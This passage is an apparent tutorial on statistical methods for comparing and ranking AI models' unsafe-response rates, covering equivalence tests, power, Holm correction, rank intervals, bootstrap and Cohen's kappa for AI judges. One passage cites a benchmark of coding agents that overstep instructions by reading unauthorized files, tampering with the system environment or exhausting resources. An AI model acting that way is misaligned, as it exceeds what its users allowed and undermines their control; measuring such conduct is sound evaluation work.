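The simplest version ignores the pairing. The evaluator starts from uniform priors and draws thousands of possible unsafe rates for each model from its updated Beta distribution. The share of draws in which A's rate is lower than D's is the probability that A is safer than D, which is 99.3%. The same calculation gives an 81% probability that A is safer than B.

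A paired version applies the same idea to the disagreements. With a uniform prior over the four cells of the table, the share of disagreements in which only A fails follows a Beta(2, 12) distribution for A and D. A is the safer model if this share is below one half, which has a probability of 99.8%. For A and B, the distribution is Beta(2, 5) and the probability is 89%. With this prior, the probability that the model with fewer failures is safer always equals 1 minus half the mid-p value. The two methods use the same evidence, but "89% likely to be safer" sounds far more conclusive than "p = 0.22". If the prior were right, an evaluator who acted on many results like the one for A and B would pick the less safe model about one time in nine.

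Bowyer and colleagues use a more elaborate paired model. Like their model for prompt families, it weights and resamples draws, but each draw contains two rates and a correlation, with a prior that favours positive correlations. It gives both an interval for the difference and the probability that one language model is safer than the other.

They tested the method on simulated pairs of models, again with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. On small tests, the non-Bayesian intervals for the difference, including the paired normal approximation and the bootstrap, contained the true value much less often than their stated coverage. The Bayesian intervals came closer to it, and the paired version was generally better than the unpaired one. They recommend the paired version and consider the unpaired one a reasonable, simpler alternative.

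As in the single-model experiment, the true rates matched the Bayesian prior, which favoured the Bayesian methods. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still approached the stated coverage at least as quickly as the paired normal approximation. With fixed rates, the two methods performed similarly when the models were equally good, and the Bayesian method did better as the gap between the models grew. Neighbours in a safety ranking are often nearly equal, so the choice of method may matter less when comparing them. The lowest unsafe rate in the fixed-rate simulations was 5%, so the results are less informative about models that fail less often.

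### When a test finds no difference

Newcombe's 95% interval for the difference in failure rates between A and B runs from −2.3 to 9.1 points, so the data are compatible with B being slightly safer than A and also with B failing 9 points more often. The p-value of 0.375 therefore doesn't show that the two models are equally safe.

Equal or nearly equal scores can also come from different answers to individual items. When *Calculation and rejection diverge* retested Claude Opus 5, the model rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 of the same 18 in another. The p-value for the difference is 1, but the model changed its verdict on 7 of the 18 items. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different questions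 right.

An equivalence test can show that any difference between two models' unsafe rates is too small to matter, though no test can show that the rates are exactly the same. The evaluator first sets an indifference margin, the largest difference in unsafe rate that would have no practical importance. The evaluator then usually runs two one-sided tests (TOST), one in each direction, to try to rule out a difference larger than the margin. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that this is the same as checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The level is 90% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on its side.

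The 90% Newcombe interval for the difference between A and B runs from −1.3 to 7.9 points. With a margin of 5 points either way, the test can't establish that the models are equivalent, because a difference of 6 or 7 points is still plausible. They would count as equivalent with a margin of 10 points, but few buyers would see unsafe rates of 4% and 14% as interchangeable. A developer who only needs to show that a new version isn't less safe than the old one can test just the upper limit.

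Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes four possible outcomes when an evaluator runs both an ordinary test and an equivalence test.

| | Within the margin | Not shown to be within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant difference** | Real but negligible | Real, and possibly important |
| **No significant difference** | Equivalent for practical purposes | Undecided |

The comparison between A and B is inconclusive, and such results are common. In the older and larger of Singh's two collections, 69% of comparisons showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. In the newer collection, the share was 78%.

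Two scores can differ significantly and still be equivalent if the difference is small enough. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used McNemar's test and found significant differences between the two languages for four models. The gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the benchmark's equivalence margin of 10 points.

The right margin depends on the decision. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how safety scores change when a model runs inside a larger program, such as one that lets it plan and act in steps. It used 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision, and four of its 12 comparisons showed equivalence. It also notes that 2 points mean something different at a score of 98% than at 70%. For a model with an unsafe rate of 4%, a 2-point increase means 50% more failures. Evaluators should fix the margin before they see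 the results, since almost any two models are equivalent within a wide enough one. Singh audited 16 equivalence claims and found none with a margin stated in advance.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size. Evaluators commonly aim for 80%. For an unpaired comparison with a 5% threshold, each model needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *d*²

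prompts, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true unsafe rates and *d* is the difference between them. The 1.96 sets the threshold and the 0.84 sets the power. If A's and B's true rates are 4% and 7%, this gives 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0651)/0.0009, or about 900 prompts per model. For a paired comparison the formula is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*u* − *d*²) / *d*²

and if the models disagree on 5% of prompts, the answer is about 430, the same prompts for both models.

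How much pairing reduces the number of prompts needed depends on how much the models' failures overlap. If B fails every prompt that A fails, the models disagree on 3% of prompts, and about 250 prompts are enough. If their failures are unrelated, they disagree on 10.4%, and the paired comparison needs 900 prompts, as many as the unpaired one. A small pilot test gives a rough estimate of *u*.

The number of prompts needed grows quickly as the gap shrinks, because *d* is squared in the denominator. The table below keeps the safer model's true rate at 4% and assumes, as in the example, that 1% of the prompts are ones that only the safer model fails.

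| True unsafe rates | Prompts per model, unpaired | Disagreement | Prompts, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 14% | 125 | 12% | 87 |
| 4% and 9% | 378 | 7% | 212 |
| 4% and 7% | 903 | 5% | 429 |
| 4% and 6% | 1,861 | 4% | 778 |
| 4% and 5% | 6,743 | 3% | 2,347 |

These formulas use the normal approximation, and the exact test needs somewhat more prompts. In Fagerland and colleagues' calculations for a 15-point difference, 80% power required an average of 113 pairs with the exact test and 104 with the mid-p test. If the prompts come in families, the evaluator should also multiply the required number of prompts by the design effect for the differences.

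Miller uses the paired formula to estimate that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, but the calculation contains a small error. He describes the two models' scores as having a correlation of 0.5, but the variance he uses, 1/9, corresponds to a correlation of 1/3. At a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1/12 and 727 questions are enough.

With 100 prompts, the comparison between A and B had little chance of detecting a difference. If their true rates are 4% and 7% and they disagree on 5% of prompts, the exact test detects the difference about 10% of the time and mid-p about 18%. A significant result would also overstate the gap. The exact test requires at least six disagreements, all against one model, to reach significance, so the observed gap would have to be at least 6 points, twice the true one.

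Showing equivalence takes even more prompts when the margin is narrow. If the true difference is zero, Lakens's approach gives

*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × *u* / *m*²

where *m* is the margin. With 5% disagreement, that is 172 prompts for a margin of 5 points, 1,071 for 2 points and 4,282 for 1 point. Singh's tables use 0.84 in place of 1.28, which is correct for a one-sided test but not for TOST, where both tests have to succeed. With the numbers in those tables, a TOST would succeed only about 60% of the time. Any true difference between the models raises the requirement further.

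The number of questions needed to test whether two models differ depends more on how often the models disagree than on how hard the questions are. Singh found that MMLU, a general knowledge test, needs nearly three times as many questions as GPQA, a harder science test, because compressed models disagree with their originals more often on MMLU.

### When there aren't enough prompts

An evaluator with a fixed set of prompts can instead calculate what gap the test could detect. Under the assumptions in the table, 100 prompts give 80% power to detect a gap of about 9 points, such as the gap between unsafe rates of 4% and 13%. The evaluator can decide in advance whether detecting a gap of that size is useful.

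Collecting several responses per question helps if the models' responses to the same question vary. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one to ten responses per question lowers the smallest detectable gap from about 13 points to under 8. That example assumes responses vary a lot, and the gain will be smaller if failures are concentrated in a few prompts.

Choosing prompts more carefully can also help. Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out questions on which two models are unlikely to disagree, and cut one benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the disagreements. In the six-model example, 64 of the 100 prompts caused no failures. Removing them after the test would not change any McNemar p-value, but replacing them beforehand with harder prompts would probably produce more disagreements from the same number of prompts. The unsafe rates would then describe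 the harder set. Evaluators should select the prompts using models other than the ones they want to compare.

Several small tests together can provide evidence that none of them provides alone. In an example from Greenland and colleagues, five studies with p-values of 0.10 each have a combined p-value of 0.01. Combining safety tests this way makes sense only if the benchmarks measure similar risks, use separate prompts and rank the two models in the same order.

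If none of this is enough, Singh advises either widening the equivalence margin and saying so, or reporting the paired difference and its interval without claiming equivalence. For A and B, the second option means reporting that B failed 3 points more often, with a 95% interval from −2.3 to 9.1 points. Calculating power afterwards from the observed gap adds no information because, as Greenland and colleagues point out, the result is only the p-value in another form.

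## Turning pairwise tests into a ranking with rank intervals

A ranked list of six models implies a claim about which model is safer for each of the 15 pairs. Testing each pair at the 0.05 threshold limits the risk of error for that pair only. To defend the whole list, an evaluator has to limit the chance of any false claim among the 15 and then show which positions remain uncertain. A rank interval shows this uncertainty as the range of ranks a model could hold given the evidence.

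### Correcting for 15 comparisons

In the six-model example, 11 of the 15 pairs have a p-value below 0.05 in McNemar's exact test. If all six models were equally safe and each test had a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, about 37% of such rankings would contain at least one false positive. This is lower than the 54% expected from 15 independent tests because these tests share models, so their errors tend to occur together.

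The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/15, or 0.0033. The chance of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the chances for each test, so it stays at or below 5% however the tests are related. The correction also lowers power. The exact test now needs at least ten disagreements to reach significance, instead of six, even when all of them go against the same model. For the 24 models on HELM Safety, which form 276 pairs, it would need at least 14.

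In 1979 Sture Holm published a version that finds at least as many differences with the same guarantee. The evaluator sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14, then 0.05/13, and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. The guarantee holds because, if *k* of the 15 pairs are really equal, at least *k* pairs remain when the evaluator reaches the first of them, counting that one. The threshold is then at most 0.05/*k*, and the chance that any of the *k* pairs has a p-value below that is at most 5%.

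| Pair | Prompts that only one model fails (safer, less safe) | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and F | 1, 28 | below 0.00001 | 0.00333 | Yes |
| B and F | 1, 25 | below 0.00001 | 0.00357 | Yes |
| C and F | 1, 23 | below 0.00001 | 0.00385 | Yes |
| A and E | 1, 19 | 0.00004 | 0.00417 | Yes |
| D and F | 1, 18 | 0.00008 | 0.00455 | Yes |
| B and E | 1, 16 | 0.00027 | 0.00500 | Yes |
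| C and E | 1, 14 | 0.00098 | 0.00556 | Yes |
| A and D | 1, 11 | 0.00635 | 0.00625 | No |
| E and F | 1, 10 | 0.01172 | not reached | No |
| D and E | 1, 9 | 0.02148 | not reached | No |
| B and D | 1, 8 | 0.03906 | not reached | No |
| A and C | 1, 6 | 0.125 | not reached | No |
| C and D | 1, 6 | 0.125 | not reached | No |
| A and B | 1, 4 | 0.375 | not reached | No |
| B and C | 1, 3 | 0.625 | not reached | No |

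Seven pairs differ significantly under either correction. The p-value for A and D is 0.0001 above Holm's threshold, and one more unsafe response from D, on a prompt that no model failed, would have lowered it to 0.0034. Under the less strict mid-p test, the differences between A and D and between E and F would also be significant. But Fagerland and colleagues checked that test at a threshold of 5%, and Holm's thresholds here are far lower, so the exact test is the safer choice.

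The correction has to cover every pair in the ranking, including pairs the evaluator doesn't discuss. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing evaluations, ranks nine models on the 14,042 MMLU questions. It applies Holm's method to all 36 pairs, although it highlights only the eight pairs of models with adjacent ranks. Three of those eight gaps were not significant, including one of 1.3 percentage points.

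Some evaluators use a weaker correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. Ten pairs in the example would be significant under it. The procedure suits a search for promising differences among many comparisons, but it doesn't give the guarantee that a ranking needs, because a single false finding can put a model in the wrong place.

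A test of about 160 tasks can support an almost complete order, even after correction, if the gaps between models are large compared with the noise in the task-by-task differences. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared nine models on a test of that size and found that 34 of 36 gaps remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The other two gaps were between neighbours in the ranking and were each less than 2 points.

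### From significant pairs to rank intervals

To get a model's rank interval, the evaluator counts the models that are significantly safer and those that are significantly less safe:

best possible rank = 1 + number of significantly safer models

worst possible rank = number of models − number of significantly less safe models

Models A, B and C are significantly safer than E, so E can't rank higher than fourth. No model is significantly less safe than E, so it could be last. Only F is significantly less safe than D, and no model is significantly safer than D, so D's interval runs from 1 to 5.

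| Model | Significantly safer models | Significantly less safe models | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | E, F | 1–4 |
| B | none | E, F | 1–4 |
| C | none | E, F | 1–4 |
| D | none | F | 1–5 |
| E | A, B, C | none | 4–6 |
| F | A, B, C, D | none | 5–6 |

If all seven findings are correct, every true rank must lie inside its interval. The chance that any of the six intervals is wrong is therefore no greater than the chance that any finding is false, which the correction limits to 5%. Missing a real difference only makes the intervals wider.

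Ranking the less safe model higher is also an error, so a finding must get the direction of the difference right. In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) guard against this error by testing each pair twice, once in each direction. Six models require 30 of these one-sided tests. In the example, applying Holm's method to all 30 leaves the same seven pairs significant.

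Mogstad and colleagues developed their intervals for ranking neighbourhoods by children's chances of moving up the income scale, and countries by school results. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2018) applies a classic test by the statistician John Tukey to hospital rankings. If every hospital were equally good, the largest gap between any two would exceed Tukey's threshold in only 5% of samples. This threshold can be less strict than Bonferroni's because it accounts for the overlap between comparisons.

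Al Mohamad and colleagues assume that the estimates are independent, which is reasonable for hospitals with different patients but not for models that answer the same prompts. The method of Mogstad and colleagues allows for correlated results. It uses the estimated correlations to simulate the largest gap, measured in standard errors.

Both methods usually rely on the normal approximation. For six independent models, Tukey's threshold is about 2.85 standard errors. A and D are 3.0 paired standard errors apart, so they would probably count as different, but that conclusion would depend on applying the normal approximation to only 12 disagreements. In *csranks*, a guide to software for these intervals, Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) describe an alternative for opinion polls that is valid at any sample size. It treats the votes for two parties as coin tosses, as the exact McNemar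 test treats disagreements here, and corrects the p-values with Holm's method.

### One model or the whole list

The intervals in the table are simultaneous: in at least 95% of repeated samples, all six contain their models' true ranks. A buyer who chose model D before the test and wants to know only its rank can use a marginal interval, which gives the same guarantee for one model and needs a correction for five comparisons instead of 15.

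*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) constructs marginal intervals by allowing a 2.5% chance of error on each side and applying Holm's method to each model's comparisons on that side. The thresholds for two-sided p-values run from 0.01 for the smallest p-value to 0.05 for the largest. With these thresholds, A and D now count as different.

| Model | Interval for this model alone | Interval as part of the whole list |
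|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| B | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| C | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| D | 2–5 | 1–5 |
| E | 5–6 | 4–6 |
| F | 6 | 5–6 |

The marginal intervals are slightly inconsistent with each other: F's interval includes only last place, yet E's interval also includes last place. Each interval has a 5% risk of being wrong, and the chance that at least one of the six is wrong can be well above 5%. Al Mohamad and colleagues point out that correcting separately for each institution is enough only for a reader interested in one of them.

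Anyone who picks a model after seeing the results needs simultaneous rank intervals. Only A, B, C and D have simultaneous intervals that start at 1, so any of them could be the safest. The evaluator can't rule out D on this evidence, even though D failed ten more prompts than A.

Mogstad and colleagues give an example of acting on estimated ranks alone. In a randomized trial in Seattle and the surrounding county, researchers helped low-income families move to areas whose estimated upward mobility was in the top third. The mobility rates in those areas were not significantly higher than elsewhere, so the classification may have reflected chance.

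The seven significant pairs in the example form a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others open. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) recommends using such an order directly instead of breaking ties arbitrarily. A buyer can reject F in favour of any of A to D and choose among those four on other grounds, such as price. In the paper's data on human preferences between models, the estimated order changed with prompt length, and the rank intervals widened for long prompts.

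### Questions, wordings or subjects

Every paired test needs a unit, which is what the evaluator counts as one observation. In the six-model example, the unit is the prompt. Larger benchmarks have several possible units, and the choice can change the rank intervals even when the scores stay the same.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) demonstrated this in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* with 15 models on MMLU. The data covered 57 subjects with 100 questions each, and every question came in 100 wordings, so each model had 570,000 graded answers. They calculated the difference between each pair of models in three ways, which gave the same average difference but different standard errors.

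| Unit | Number of units | Result | What the ranking applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 570,000 | A clear order, with one rank per model | This set of questions and wordings |
| Wording, averaged over all questions | 100 | Almost as clear | New wordings of the same questions |
| Subject, averaged over its questions and wordings | 57 | Overlapping intervals, with three models that could be fourth | New subjects of the same kind |

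The ranking blurs because models' relative performance varies much more between subjects than between wordings. In virology, almost all 15 models were statistically equivalent, while in clinical knowledge several distinct groups appeared. The smaller number of units doesn't explain the blurring, since the order stayed clear when the wording analysis was repeated with 57 randomly chosen wordings.

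Treating every answer as a separate unit is the weakest choice for most purposes because it supports no conclusion about questions outside the test. It also makes tiny gaps between models statistically significant. When Neuhof and Benjamini counted a model as better only if it led by more than an indifference margin of 2 percentage points, the rank intervals overlapped whichever unit they used.

For a safety benchmark, the corresponding choice is often between prompts and hazard categories. Suppose the 100 prompts in the example covered ten hazards, and the evaluator wanted the ranking to hold for new hazards. Each pair of models would then have ten observations, one per hazard. An exact test that counts the hazards on which each model is safer would pass the Bonferroni threshold only if one model were safer on all ten (p = 0.002), and with nine hazards no result could pass.

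An evaluator can also account for questions and groups of questions in one regression. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses this approach to extend Miller's paired and clustered standard errors from two models to any number. It applies the method to six open models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects and corrects for multiple comparisons.

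### Predicting a rank on a new task

Even with subjects as the unit, a rank interval describes average performance across subjects. A buyer with one use in mind may care more about how a model would rank on a single new task. Neuhof and Benjamini propose a rank prediction interval for this. The evaluator constructs a rank interval for the model on each task in the benchmark. The prediction interval then runs from a low quantile of the lower ends to a high quantile of the upper ends.

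One demonstration used 47 MMLU subjects and kept ten others for checking. Its interval ran from the 12th-smallest lower end to the 36th-smallest upper end of the subjects' rank intervals. If a new subject comes from the same population, its interval is equally likely to fall at any place in the sorted lists. Each end therefore has at most a 25% chance of not reaching far enough to cover it, and the subject-level intervals add a 5% risk of error. This leaves a guaranteed coverage of 45%, a low figure chosen to show a model's typical range. In simulations without ties, intervals with the same 50% setting contained the true rank 73% to 99% of the time.

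Higher guarantees require many tasks. With ten hazard categories and 95% intervals within each, the best possible guarantee is about 77%. Adding prompts within each category narrows the category-level intervals, but the prediction interval stays wide if the model's rank really changes from one hazard to the next. A wide prediction interval can also result solely from having too few prompts per category, so the evaluator should check the category-level intervals too.

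### Bootstrap ranks

The bootstrap is a simpler way to get rank intervals. The evaluator resamples the 100 prompts thousands of times, keeping all six models' results for a prompt together, and ranks the models after each draw. The middle 95% of a model's ranks is its interval. This method takes a few lines of code and accounts for the overlap in failures. It also gives easily explained figures, such as the share of draws in which a model comes first.

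Zhou and colleagues used this method for their 16 models, also redrawing the five runs of each programming problem. Only 3 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models were distinguishable at the 95% level. Scores in those three pairs differed by 7 to 8 percentage points, and scores in the other pairs differed by 5.5 points or less. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 86.7%, but came first or tied for first in just 57% of draws. All but one of the models had rank intervals spanning two to four positions. The team didn't correct for multiple comparisons, since that could only have left more pairs unresolved.

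Bootstrap intervals are often too narrow when models are nearly equal. In the six-model example, B is safer than A in about 5% of draws and C is safer than A in about 1%, so A's bootstrap interval is 1–2. E is fifth and F is sixth in more than 99% of draws. The counting method gives wider intervals of 1–4 for A, 4–6 for E and 5–6 for F.

The difference arises because the bootstrap treats the observed gaps as the true ones. If A and B were equally safe, one would usually fail fewer prompts by chance. Bootstrap samples would vary around that chance gap instead of zero, and would mostly repeat the same order. Mogstad and colleagues prove that the method can't guarantee its stated coverage with more than two models, and that when a model is tied with others, coverage falls toward zero as the number of models grows.

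In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% with ties. Intervals from the counting method contained them 99.9% of the time without ties and 98% with ties. The bootstrap also fails when models have close but unequal unsafe rates, and the safest models tend to be close together because they all rarely fail.

One fix is to draw fewer prompts than the test contains. The scores then vary more from draw to draw, so small observed gaps matter less and nearly equal models swap ranks more often. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) applied this method to SWE-bench Verified, which had 500 software tasks and 173 entries at the time. They drew 268 tasks in each sample. Two entries shared first place, and each had an 80% rank interval from 1 to 6. Xu and colleagues prove that the method works as the number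 of tasks grows, but they know of no generally valid rule for choosing how many to draw. For a test with six models and 100 prompts, the counting method is more dependable.

### Why the top score is too flattering

The top-ranked model's measured unsafe rate is also usually too low, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. Each model's rate is an unbiased estimate on its own, but a model ranks first partly because it is safe and partly because it was lucky with the prompts.

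Suppose six models all had a true unsafe rate of 10% and their failures were unrelated. On 100 prompts, the lowest of the six observed rates would be about 6% on average, and the highest about 14%. The bias in these extremes is smaller if the models tend to fail the same prompts, because their scores then rise and fall together. Quadrupling the number of prompts would roughly halve the bias. It comes from chance, not from developers training on the test, so keeping the prompts private doesn't remove it.

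Xu and colleagues estimate the bias from the same smaller draws. For each draw, they subtract the winner's score on the full test from its score in the draw. They then average these differences and scale the result down to the size of the full test. On SWE-bench Verified, this correction lowers the leaders' score by 0.9 points, from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

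To check the method, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. An evaluator who can get new prompts doesn't need the correction, because retesting the winner on them gives an unbiased estimate.

The winner's confidence interval needs adjusting too. One approach calculates the interval on the condition that the model came first. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that these conditional intervals can become infinitely long when the best candidates are close, as they often are in safety rankings. A hybrid method avoids this by combining conditional intervals with intervals that hold for all candidates at once. Other methods add random noise to the selection. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports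 that its version gives shorter intervals than existing approaches while choosing winners almost as well.

For a small test, the easiest intervals to calculate are those that hold for all candidates simultaneously. The evaluator divides the 5% error equally among the six models and gives each a 99.2% Clopper–Pearson interval. All six intervals then contain their models' true rates in at least 95% of samples, so the winner's interval is valid whichever model wins. A's interval runs from 0.6% to 12.3%. If the evaluator had chosen A before the test, a 95% interval would have been enough, and it would run from 1.1% to 9.9%.

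## Checking the judge against people with Cohen's kappa

The intervals and tests so far assume that every label from the judge is correct. To find out how often the judge is wrong, an evaluator asks people to label some of the same responses without seeing the judge's labels, then compares the two sets of labels. These responses form the validation set, which often has only one or two hundred responses, so the estimates of the judge's error rates are uncertain too.

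### Two error rates from 100 responses

Suppose the evaluator in the six-model example has people label 100 responses.

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: unsafe** | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| **People: safe** | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| **Total** | 22 | 78 | 100 |

We treat the people's labels as correct. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses that the judge labels unsafe, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of safe responses that it labels safe, here 76 of 80, or 95%. The other 5% of the safe responses are false positives.

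Each rate comes from only part of the validation set. Wilson's formula gives an interval of 70% to 97% for the sensitivity and 2% to 12% for the false-positive rate. The interval for the false-positive rate is 10 points wide, while the three best models, A, B and C, lie within 5 points of each other. False positives matter most for the safest models, because nearly all their responses are safe. At a rate of 5%, the judge would flag about five of 100 responses from a model that never failed, and it flagged only four of A's. An evaluator can use these error rates to correct the scores, but the corrected scores will include the uncertainty in the rates.

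### Agreement beyond chance

Many papers summarize the table in one number. The simplest is percent agreement, which is 94% here (18 + 76 out of 100). Percent agreement can make a useless judge look good when one label is much more common than the other. A judge that called all 100 responses safe would agree with people 80% of the time but miss every unsafe one.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

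kappa = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*)

*Pₒ* is the observed agreement and *Pₑ* is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels were unrelated. People labeled 20% of the responses unsafe, and the judge labeled 22% unsafe. Unrelated labels with those frequencies would both be "unsafe" for 0.20 × 0.22 = 4.4% of responses and both "safe" for 0.80 × 0.78 = 62.4%, so *Pₑ* is 66.8%. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.668)/(1 − 0.668), or 0.82. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement equal to chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

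The approximate standard error is

√(*Pₒ*(1 − *Pₒ*)/*n*) / (1 − *Pₑ*)

or 0.072 in the example, which gives a 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.96.

The chance correction can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 language models as judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences. Percent agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51, which implies about 69% agreement by chance alone.

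Kappa doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. Suppose one judge misses six of the 20 unsafe responses and never flags a safe one, while another catches all 20 but flags six safe ones. Both agree with people on 94 of the 100 responses, and their kappas are 0.79 and 0.83, but the first would give an unsafe rate of 14% and the second 26%. Anyone using a judge's scores needs the four counts in the table, or at least the sensitivity and specificity.

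### The same judge on safer models

Kappa also depends on how common unsafe responses are. The next table keeps the judge's sensitivity at 90% and specificity at 95%, and varies only the share of truly unsafe responses. The last column shows AC1, the statistician Kilem Gwet's alternative to kappa.

| Truly unsafe | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 94.0% | 0.82 | 0.91 |
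| 10% | 94.5% | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 4% | 94.8% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 95.0% | 0.25 | 0.95 |

When 4% of responses are unsafe, the judge labels 8.4% unsafe, and more than half of those are false alarms. Chance agreement rises to 88.3%, so each disagreement lowers kappa more. The interval around kappa also widens. With 100 responses, a kappa of 0.56 at this base rate has an approximate interval of 0.19 to 0.93.

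An evaluator who validated this judge separately on two models, with unsafe rates of 31% and 4%, would therefore expect kappas of about 0.85 and 0.56, and might wrongly conclude that the judge makes more errors on the safer model. For the same reason, kappas from two benchmarks are comparable only if unsafe responses are about equally common in both.

### Is that a fault?

Statisticians have argued about this property for decades, and recent studies of AI judges have drawn opposite conclusions from it. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are lopsided by design, and instead reports AC1 and a variant of kappa called PABAK, which for two labels is twice the percent agreement minus 1. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, also expected lopsided labels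 but chose kappa because they considered it robust to the imbalance.

Kappa is criticized because it can give a very low score to a judge with high agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* presents Gwet's argument that kappa's formula for chance agreement, *Pₑ*, is wrong. Under this formula, *Pₑ* can approach 1, as if the raters were guessing on nearly every item. AC1 replaces it with 2*π*(1 − *π*), where *π* is the average of the two raters' unsafe rates. This value never exceeds 0.5 and shrinks as one label becomes rare.

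The defence of kappa is that it falls because the evidence really is weaker. Suppose 4% of responses are unsafe and a judge labels everything safe. Its kappa is 0, but its AC1 is 0.96, higher than the 0.94 of the judge that catches 90% of failures. PABAK also wrongly ranks it higher (0.92 against 0.90). Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out more generally that kappa is 0 whenever two raters' labels are unrelated, while AC1 can be positive or negative.

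A low base rate can pull kappa towards zero but not below it. Kappa is negative only when sensitivity and specificity add up to less than 100%, which means that the judge flags a smaller share of real violations than of acceptable behaviour. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions, compared a Gemini 3 Flash judge with human annotators. Kappa was 0.85 for unauthorized file reading but −0.01 for tampering with the system environment and −0.02 for exhausting its resources. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the rarity of those violations, which doesn't explain why they are below zero. If people mark two violations in 200 outputs and the judge marks two different outputs, agreement is 98% and kappa is −0.01. The judge has missed both violations, but two are too few to show whether it would catch others.

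AC1 for that example is 0.98. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* found the same pattern in a table where all the agreement was on one label, with a negative kappa and an AC1 close to the percent agreement.

When failures are rare, a high AC1 for a safety judge is more dangerous than a low kappa, because it can hide that the judge misses those failures. An evaluator who gets a low kappa should check the counts. Sensitivity and specificity don't change with the base rate in this arithmetic, so they are better summaries to apply from one model to another. They can still change in practice if the safer models' rare failures are harder to spot.

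### Partial credit and more than two raters

Some safety tests use ordered labels, such as refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Ordinary kappa counts a confusion between neighbouring labels as a complete disagreement. Weighted kappa counts it as partial agreement when calculating both the observed and the expected agreement.

The choice of weights can change kappa a lot. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) uses records of 149 patients in Winnipeg whom two neurologists had sorted into certain, probable, possible and doubtful cases of multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same category for 64 patients, which gives a kappa of 0.21. If neighbouring categories count as agreement, they agree on 128 patients and kappa is 0.60. Both figures are correct, but an evaluator who tries several sets of weights and reports the highest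 kappa will exaggerate the judge's reliability.

According to the lecture notes *Measurement in Health and Disease*, kappa tends to rise when an evaluator merges neighbouring categories on an ordered scale, because most errors are between neighbours. If errors are equally likely to fall in any category, merging tends to lower kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement you would expect if you pooled all the labels and dealt them out at random. It can handle any number of raters, missing labels and ordered scales, which helps when each person labels only part of the validation set. Like kappa, it depends on base rates. On the invented validation set, alpha is 0.82, the same as kappa, but it would be about 0.55 if 4% of the items were unsafe. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), three people scored 1,994 chatbot answers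 for accuracy. Alpha was 0.79, and so was a weighted form of Fleiss's kappa, which extends kappa to several raters.

### Where "substantial" and "almost perfect" come from

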